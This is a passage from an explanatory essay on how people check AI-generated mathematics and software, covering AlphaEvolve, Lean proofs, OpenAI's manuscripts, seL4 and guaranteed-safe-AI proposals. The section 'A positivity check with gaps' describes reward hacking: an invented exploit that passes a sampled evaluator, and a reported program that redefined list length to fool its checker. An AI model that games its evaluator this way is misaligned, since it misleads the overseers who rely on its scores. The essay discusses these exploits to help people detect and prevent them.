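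### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two.

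How legible the programs were depended on what the team asked for. In "search mode", each program is itself a search procedure. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and the final object often comes from a chain of procedures that each specialised in one stage. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret. The team used this mode when it only wanted a good object, which mathematicians can study separately from the code. But the object may be no easier to understand. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve found a highly irregular function made of 50,000 steps, which is too complex for a person to take in, although a computer can check it.

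That is often good enough. In an update from Google DeepMind (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes using such tools to look for counterexamples to possible inequalities. A counterexample refutes an inequality even if the program that found it is hard to understand.

In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem. One of these problems concerns points with three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set is a set of such points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

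p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points. The construction fits in one line of algebra and slightly refines the best earlier bound. Deep Think, a separate Google AI system, worked out size formulas and proofs for constructions like this one, and the mathematicians compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes.

The team found that giving AlphaEvolve the best earlier solutions only for small sizes helped it write interpretable programs that worked across a wide range of sizes. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas. This is probably because a program with many examples can improve its score by handling them one at a time, whereas a program with few examples needs a pattern that carries over to other sizes.

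### A positivity check with gaps

All of these searches depend on the evaluator. In evaluator exploitation, a program scores well through a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward hacking. Georgiev and colleagues saw it repeatedly and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that their evaluators sometimes tested a condition that has to hold everywhere, such as positivity, at only a limited number of points. A participant's blog post, *math discovery at scale*, also mentions degenerate solutions and evaluators that were too tolerant of approximate answers.

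An invented example shows how the sampling flaw works. Suppose the task is to find a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The right answer is obviously zero everywhere. The evaluator tests f at 101 evenly spaced points, with a small tolerance for rounding errors:

```
def evaluate(f):
    for k in range(101):
        if f(k / 100) < -1e-9:
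            return None            # rejected
    return -average(f, 0, 1)       # lower average, higher score
```

A search could then produce this:

```
def f(x):
    return -1000 * sin(100 * pi * x) ** 2
```

The sine is zero whenever x is a multiple of 1/100, so f is zero at all 101 test points and passes, but it is negative everywhere else. Its average is −500, a better score than the legitimate answer gets, and replacing 1000 with a million would improve the score further.

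A reader can quickly spot the trick in the code. A square is never negative, so −1000 times a square is never positive. The number 100 is also suspicious, because nothing in the task calls for it and it matches the spacing of the evaluator's test points. A graph could be less helpful than the code, since plotting f at the same 101 points would show a flat line at zero.

Here too, the score reveals the exploit, because a function that is never negative can't have a negative average. But on an open problem, nobody knows the best possible score, so an exploit that gained only a little would look like a new record. Many genuine records improve on the previous one only in the third or fourth decimal place.

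Reading the program works less well in search mode. An ordinary optimisation procedure that lowers f wherever doing so improves the score could arrive at much the same function. Its code would contain no suspicious sine or 100, because the flaw is in the evaluator that computes the score. A reviewer would have to read the evaluator and notice the gaps between the test points.

A limit on how fast the function can change would close the gaps between test points. Every x lies within 0.005 of a test point. If f never changes faster than L per unit of x, it can't fall more than 0.005 × L below its value at the nearest test point. An evaluator that requires f to be at least 0.005 × L at every test point therefore guarantees that f is never negative. The function above has a maximum slope of about 314,000, so it would need to be at least 1,571 at the test points, but it is zero there. The evaluator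 could also accept only step functions. A function with 50,000 steps has at most 50,000 values, and a computer can check them all.

### Who reads the programs

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians outside Google who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians mostly didn't read them. They looked at the score over time, the objects the programs had built and pictures of those objects, and used short AI-written summaries to decide which programs to examine more closely.

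Exploits were common, and one participant recalled that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In one case, a program defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to work with whatever the program returns, so an evaluator that checks the length of such a list can get a false value. A reader would spot this at once, since no legitimate solution needs to redefine length, but the exploit can go unnoticed if nobody reads the code.

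Google's interface includes an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before a run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it useful, but new exploits still appeared during runs. The mathematicians therefore tended to start with short experiments, see what went wrong, fix the evaluator and try again.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician Gergely Bérczi worked in the same way, with about ten runs on each of three problems. He regards the evaluator as the mathematical specification, because changing it changes what the experiment means. His evaluators relabelled each test case at random several times and typically kept the worst score, or close to it, so that a program couldn't succeed by relying on arbitrary labels.

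His simplest example is packing equal circles into a square. The program supplies only the centres. The evaluator measures the distance from each centre to the nearest side and half the distance between each pair of centres, and takes the smallest of these numbers as the radius. Because the evaluator calculates the radius itself, there is little to exploit apart from rounding errors.

Statistical problems rarely allow such an exact test. In *InferenceEvolve*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) evolved programs that use data to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a training scheme. The programs also had to give a range that contains the true effect 90 percent of the time. A very wide range would nearly always contain it but be useless, so one version of the evaluator penalises width. The researchers also reserved some datasets for testing the final program. This guards against programs that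 merely fit the search data, though it wouldn't catch a flaw that the final test shares with the evaluator.

A good evaluator is therefore the most valuable thing to read in a program search, because it stays fixed during a run while the search generates thousands of programs. Unfortunately, people increasingly have AI write the evaluator too. Google's interface drafts one from a plain-English description, and Bérczi used AI-generated code for his.

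### Halstead effort and the simplest good program

Since AlphaEvolve can improve several scores at once, researchers can ask it for simple programs directly. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this with Halstead effort, an old formula from software engineering that estimates how hard a program is to understand. It counts operators, such as + and =, and operands, which are the variables and numbers they act on. If a program has n₁ different operators and n₂ different operands, and uses them N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

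effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

The two programs that MIPS extracted for adding the last five numbers are a good test of the formula. The tidy one uses 2 operators 10 times and 11 operands 16 times, which gives an effort of about 140. The untidy one uses 3 operators 25 times and 18 operands 28 times, which gives about 543. The formula rates the tidy version as easier, as a human reader would. But it only counts symbols, so it can't measure difficulty that comes from what happens when a program runs, as with Rule 110.

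In the study, 411 people and four language models each played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. AlphaEvolve searched for programs that predicted a player's next move from the game so far, and scored them on accuracy and Halstead effort. The accuracy score is roughly the probability a program assigned to the player's actual moves, so random guessing scores one third.

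Many of the resulting programs were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in complexity. For each player, the researchers therefore studied the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the most accurate one. This tolerance is about half a percentage point of probability, a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a program that people can read.

The programs for human players and for GPT OSS 120B, the weakest of the language models, count how often the opponent has played each move. Those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro count how often each move follows each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. Against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the simple counts would be about equal and reveal no pattern, while the Gemini table would show that paper always follows rock. Wang and colleagues suggest that these richer models of the opponent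 explain why the stronger language models won more often than people did.

The researchers present the programs as hypotheses about the players, since a program can predict someone's moves without working the way that person thinks. The same caution applied to the Python programs for attention heads. The most accurate programs from the search matched a neural network on two of the five sets of players and beat it on the other three. The simpler, more readable programs that the researchers studied were almost as accurate, scoring less than 0.005 lower.

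The balance between simplicity and performance is different when people are trying to set records. Kravatskiy and colleagues briefly tried using code complexity as a second criterion in a search for better packings and found no benefit. Their record for fitting 11 hexagons into a larger one beat AlphaEvolve's by 0.0056 on a side length of about 3.93. With margins that small, accepting a slightly worse packing in exchange for simpler code could lose the record.

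### Editing what the search produced

Kravatskiy and colleagues made their programs easier to work with by fixing their structure in advance. They asked the language model for three functions rather than a complete packing program. One function creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it at random. A fixed loop of ordinary code repeatedly disturbs and improves the arrangement, keeping each change that doesn't make it worse.

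The functions evolved for 11 hexagons also set records for 12, 15 and 16. But the best program from a standard search, also evolved for 11, produced overlapping hexagons when the team tried it on 12. A researcher then made three small changes to the evolved functions, replacing a standard optimisation routine, softening some penalties and loosening some limits. The edited version set further records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons. For 23, the side of the enclosing hexagon fell from 5.4848 to 5.4000.

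This is some of the best evidence that people can maintain machine-written programs. The editor knew what each part was for and could improve one without breaking the others, which wasn't true of c12 when an automatic tool adjusted its constants. But the editor belonged to the team that designed the three-part structure, and MYCIN was also easiest for its builders to change.

### Making the search understandable

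Even when the final program is clear, a user may want to know what else the search tried, why it abandoned some ideas and whether it is still making progress. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight programmers and researchers who had explored a record of 50 evolved programs in the interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The participants complained of too much information overall and too little about the idea behind each program, which was what they wanted. A computer scientist on the research team had been copying code into ChatGPT to ask what it did.

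EvoMaestro draws the programs as a family tree, groups them by strategy and uses a language model to explain them, down to individual lines. Users can also suggest a change in plain English, merge two programs or exclude one from producing descendants.

The same computer scientist used it for about 16 hours over a week on a network-routing problem, without writing any code. He noticed that the best programs ran for at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and suggested that the leading one keep searching until the time ran out. This raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the program with a different one raised it to 45,000, and the search eventually reached 45,800. He is a co-author and very experienced with such systems, so he is not a typical user, and Liang and colleagues present his week only as an illustration.

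They also ran a user study in which 12 people used EvoMaestro and the ShinkaEvolve interface for 25 minutes each. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated how well they could understand the search at 6.20 on average with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the ShinkaEvolve interface. Their median rating of mental workload was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 without it. The AI explanations were the most popular feature, although one participant found them too wordy and avoided them.

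These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, which is a weaker measure than Kim's test of whether people could predict what a program would do. The explanations come from a language model, and Liang and colleagues warn that they may be plausible but wrong. A user misled by one could give the same high rating as a user who had read the code correctly. The study also used only 50 programs per search, while a single AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands.

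## Machine-checked proofs and AI-written software, 2009–2026

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve kept finding programs that exploited gaps in their evaluators. A proof assistant is an evaluator with far fewer gaps. It is software that checks each step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. AI systems now write much more mathematics and software than people can read. A proof assistant can check this output no matter how unreliable the system that wrote it is, provided someone has formally stated what must be proved.

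### How a small kernel checks a large proof

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, treats a proof as a kind of program. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The letter h stands for a proof of "P and Q". The second line splits h into a proof of P and a proof of Q, then combines them in the opposite order.

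Every expression in Lean has a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check the theorem, Lean works out the type of the second line and compares it with the statement in the first. If the halves were in the wrong order, the second line would prove "P and Q" instead of "Q and P", and Lean would reject the proof.

Lean's *kernel* makes this comparison, and it is tiny compared with the rest of the system. Mathematicians also use large tools that fill in routine steps. Those tools may have bugs, and so may the AI model that wrote the proof, but this doesn't affect the result because the kernel checks every finished proof in the same way, whatever produced it. A reader still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer, but can rely on them less by running a second checker that someone else wrote.

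So an opaque producer can yield a product that deserves complete trust, at least as a proof of the formal statement.

### A correct proof about the wrong primes

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. This invented example claims that every whole number has a prime divisor:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : Nat, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem has_prime_divisor (n : Nat) :
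    ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n :=
  ⟨1, fun d hd => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp hd), Nat.one_dvd n⟩
```

The definition calls n prime if its only divisors are 1 and n itself. This includes 1, which mathematicians do not count as prime, but the mistake is easy to miss. The proof uses 1 as the "prime" divisor of every number, so every step is valid but the theorem is trivial. Under the usual definition the theorem would be false, because 1 has no prime divisor. If the definition also required n to be at least 2, the kernel would reject the proof.

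Some of Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer in the same way. Subtraction on its natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These choices are convenient, but a statement that uses them may be weaker or stronger than it looks. A research theorem may rest on hundreds of definitions, so checking its meaning involves checking those definitions as well as the final statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, helps a good deal because many people have already used its definitions and would probably have noticed a bad one.

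### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, looks for Lean proofs in much the way that the company's earlier systems looked for moves in chess and Go. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* counts it among hybrid neurosymbolic systems. People usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, which are short commands such as "use induction on n". After each tactic, Lean displays the goals that remain. AlphaProof works as follows:

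1. A neural network reads the remaining goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
2. Lean applies a tactic and returns the new goals, or reports that the tactic failed.
3. A tree search spends most of its effort on the lines that look closest to completion. If a tactic splits a goal into several cases, the search has to prove all of them.
4. Once no goals remain, the proof is complete, and the network trains on it.

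The network needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also made up variations and trained on those before returning to the originals.

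At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and their combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so mistranslation did not affect the result. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

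Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, was impressed that a program could find such a non-obvious construction. The proofs do little to explain how anybody might have thought of it. A tactic proof lists the commands but not the goals that each one leaves, so a reader without Lean running has to work out those goals. With Lean running, the reader can see that every step works, but not why it was chosen. MYCIN's tetracycline rule likewise left out its reason.

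The alternative at the time was for people to check the proofs. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score with proofs in ordinary language, and according to The Decoder, three former Olympiad medallists had to grade them.

### The 722 manuscripts

The limits of grading proofs by hand were clear by February 2026, when an OpenAI model tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right, but experts had by then rejected one it had been confident about.

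OpenAI then turned to Lean. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes as 249 pages of results, each with a formal proof. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

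On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42 percent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI said some of the others could contain issues and promised quick fixes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

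OpenAI made its first corrections within a day, when it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi notes that all three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel catches this kind of mistake because the step after a wrong sign does not follow. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint reports that the problems included statements, hypotheses and proofs, as well as citations, which Lean can't check.

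Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate, because hardly anyone could have read the rest by then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about proofs without a Lean check. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve.

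### What mathematicians could follow

Opinions of the writing varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he had looked at cited other people's work better. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin", according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

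The most important manuscript fared much better. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from a well-understood set, all the zeros should have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real part is below 1, but the gap they could prove shrank towards nothing as the imaginary part grew. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a fixed limit of 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, explains that a second manuscript proves only the weaker limit of 11/12 and that people had edited it to make it easier to read.

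Specialists worked through the argument in about two weeks. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Dunn said later in October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) rightly distinguishes between whether a proof is correct and whether other people can follow it. Software can settle much of the question of correctness, but only people can tell whether a proof is understandable. Readers had unusual advantages in this case because the result was important enough to attract experts immediately, people had already improved the text, and the proof used techniques that two of its readers, Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, had helped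 develop. Few of the other manuscripts can count on having all these advantages.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

A manuscript with a Lean proof has another weakness, which is that the two may not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this first with a school-level example. They claimed that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true, but gave a false proof. It relied on the factorisation

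(x − 1)(x + 1)²

This equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write their argument in Lean. It returned a proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted the new proof, but that did not confirm the original argument, which used the wrong factorisation.

They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper bounds the result of an operation using the derivatives of its input. To bound the result's derivatives of order m, the paper requires the input's derivatives up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorems are weaker because they require derivatives up to order m + 5, and they use a different infinite series. The paper and the Lean code also give different bounds on a pressure term and prove them by different arguments.

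Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has still been proved, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it is true are reading an argument that no machine has checked.

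Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which is harder in general than the halting problem. This worst-case result doesn't prevent someone from translating a particular paper faithfully. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes. AI companies could run comparisons like this before they publish.

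### seL4: 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof

Software raises the same questions, and the best-measured case is older than any of these AI systems. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware (and no relation to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that they had proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. They reported the cost in detail:

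| | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines |
| Work on designing and writing the kernel | about 2 person-years |
| Work on the proof | about 20 person-years |

The proof has about 23 lines for every line of C, and it took about nine times as much work as the program. Nearly half of that work went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, so the team expected a second kernel to take much less work.

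They proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows, so the kernel never crashes or overruns its memory, whatever the programs running on it do. Testing and early use had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144.

The team listed the theorem's assumptions, which were that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the need to assume a correct compiler for some processors. The original theorem also didn't cover timing, so it didn't rule out a program learning a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

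This is a much better basis for trust than a reader's impression that the code looks right. It is also a better basis for maintenance than XCON's engineers had, because after any edit the proof assistant checks whether the old theorem still holds. But the team found that a small change could require a lot of new proof if it interacted with many parts of the kernel.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be proved

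A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule out this kind of achievement. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and only some programs have it.

The proof turns any such decider into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether some program P halts on an input x, you could write

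```
def q(numbers):
    P(x)
    return sorted(numbers)
```

This program, q, runs P first, ignores its output, and then sorts. It sorts every list correctly if P halts and never returns anything if P runs forever. The tool's result for q would therefore show whether P halts, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

The theorem is about deciding *every* program, but people can choose which programs they accept. A developer can write a program with the proof in mind and discard any design that makes the proof difficult. The seL4 team did this by first writing a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to reason about than C, and by avoiding features of C that would have complicated the proof. A customer can refuse any program that comes without a proof. The customer's computer then only has to check the proof, which is a finite task.

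Rice's theorem is more of a problem for someone analysing arbitrary code they have received than for someone producing a program and its proof together. This difference matters when an AI writes the code, because people can ask it for both at once, and recovering a proof from code written without one may be much harder.

### Language models that write verified code

Programs with proofs used to be too expensive for most purposes. Language models could change that, since the proof checker's kernel will accept a valid proof even after a hundred failed attempts.

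Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't rank the languages fairly. Still, verified programs are easier to produce in Dafny, because it passes most of the proof to an automatic solver. Dafny's users have to trust that solver, which is a large program, so they trust much more code than Lean's users do.

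Ye and colleagues (2025) scored models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs in *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming problems in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best general model they tested wrote correct code for 61 percent of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51 percent, and a successful proof for under 4 percent.

The last figure is surely out of date. In late 2026, Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems listed 264 solutions by the leading system, Axiom Prover. The problems are mathematical, but solving them takes the same skill in writing Lean proofs as verifying programs does. The middle figure deserves more attention, because a checker gives an AI immediate feedback on a bad proof but none on a bad specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns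 an empty list can be proved to meet it in one line. To exclude that program, the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

seL4's specification was long, but its subject was at least a definite machine with definite operations. Much ordinary software has nothing comparable. Nobody has written down exactly what a web page should look like or when a recommendation is useful, and a proof about an AI system's effects on the world needs a still harder kind of specification.

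### Half a million lines in 11 days

Most AI-written code therefore has no proof. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described using AI to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program for another language or system without changing what it does.

That is about 48,700 lines a day. A fast reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 weeks of full-time work, to read the whole port, which took eleven days to produce. One person cannot keep up, and a team large enough to do so would cancel much of the saving. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had already faced this problem and mostly stopped reading its programs.

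Developers have to rely on tests instead of reading the code. A port is unusually well suited to testing because the old program can serve as the specification. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference, and any tests for the old version still apply. If the new language has a stricter compiler, it can also rule out some classes of error. New software has no older version to compare with, so its tests depend on how well someone anticipates what might go wrong.

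Even very thorough testing covers a tiny part of what a program can do. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Developers therefore test only a sample of inputs, and the 144 defects in seL4 show that this can miss defects even in a small program written by experts.

Tests are also weaker when an AI writes the code, because an AI that works towards passing them can produce programs that exploit their flaws, as the AlphaEvolve program that redefined "length" did. Developers should keep some tests where the model can neither see nor edit them. They should also read a few parts of the code themselves, starting with whatever handles passwords, money or other people's data. The code that has to be correct is usually a small fraction of the total, and a proof is most likely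 to be worth the effort there.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. He published it as Lean code instead of a paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives its length as 17 million lines, about 85 times that of the seL4 proof. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. A group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid.

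The proof could be wrong only if all of those checkers had unnoticed bugs, as Understanding AI writes, or if the formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib has contained a statement of the hypothesis for years, and it is only a few lines long. A mathematician can compare it and the definitions behind it with the textbook version in an afternoon, without reading the 17 million lines that the machine checks.

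So the check gives mathematicians a fact they can use. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and those consequences now hold without that assumption. But mathematicians don't yet understand why it is true. They hoped that a proof would bring new ideas they could apply elsewhere, and Understanding AI reports that this one is too long and rough to tell whether it does. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects other people to simplify the argument massively. That could happen soon, since they already know from the check that the proof is correct.

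Li (2026) points out in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that a formal check supports the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints, but not that anyone can explain why. The lack of an explanation is disappointing for a finished theorem, but it can be a practical problem for software, because requirements change. A proof checker can detect that an old proof no longer works, but not whether the new requirement is sensible or which part of the design should change to accommodate it. Engineers can ask an AI for a new program and a new proof, and they may get both within hours. They still have to read the new specification themselves, because no checker can determine whether it describes what they want.

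## Proposals to prove that an AI system is safe, 2023–2026

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed using machine-checked proofs to show that an AI system won't harm people. Such a proof requires a specification that refers to people and a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need neither, because the formal statement of the hypothesis refers only to mathematical objects.

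### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Their plan has three steps:

1. Neural networks learn how to do a task, because they are much better than other methods at learning from data.
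2. AI turns what the networks have learned into ordinary code with a proof. A language model can write the code directly, or interpretability tools can extract it from a trained network, as MIPS did for binary addition.
3. Chips and operating systems everywhere refuse to run powerful code that lacks a valid proof.

The second step would make the deployed system symbolic. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that neural networks succeed because they are easy to train, and that they have no special advantage after training. If so, equivalent code should perform just as well. MIPS produced such code only for very small tasks, so there is little evidence yet that anyone could do the same for a language model.

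Under the proposal, secure chips would also control other machines. If a terrorist group wanted to release an engineered virus, the design software would not produce a sequence, and the DNA synthesis machine would not make it, without a proof that it was safe for humans. Drones would not fly to spread it. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the proposal, Tegmark (2023) said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible.

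Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to guaranteed control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a claim has a proof from some axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. If a system has no proof of safety, then some allowed situation is unsafe, and they expect a sufficiently intelligent adversary to find it. This argument works for a computer whose finite set of states the axioms describe completely, but it is less convincing for the physical world, because the axioms may allow situations that never occur. If a description of a water tank omits the size of the drain, nobody can prove from it that the tank won't empty in a minute, even if the real drain is too small for that to happen.

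### Three parts and their levels

In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in proposing a more general framework. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three parts that would together give an AI system a safety guarantee. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof certificate, which is checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

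The AI system itself may remain a black box, but the world model and the specification must be legible.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. The figure may stop applying if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

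They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models have six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
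| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Verifiers are ranked from Level 0 to Level 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and Levels 1 to 3 are increasingly systematic forms of testing. At Levels 4 and 5, automated tools search for inputs that make the system fail, and Level 5 tools also examine its internal states. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8 adds a way to calculate how much remains uncovered after a limited time. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the probability of failure according to the world model, and that limit may be zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

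Dalrymple and colleagues consider only Levels 8 to 10 strong. They think Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker with just 300 lines of Python.

Specifications range from 0, the weakest, to 7. Level 6 covers comprehensive safety properties that take substantial effort to formalise, and Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. Even much simpler goals are hard to state. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice depends on what happens after someone follows the advice. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful avoids this problem, but it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

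### A proof about a water tank

In a hypothetical example, a controller has to keep the water level in a tank between two limits. Once a minute it reads the level, then switches the pump on if the level is below 50 cm and off otherwise.

- **World model:** in each minute, the pump adds 6 cm if it is on, and people using the taps remove between 0 and 4 cm.
- **Specification:** every reading must be between 20 and 80 cm.

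The tank starts at 50 cm. To prove that the controller is safe, suppose that one reading is within the limits, and consider the next:

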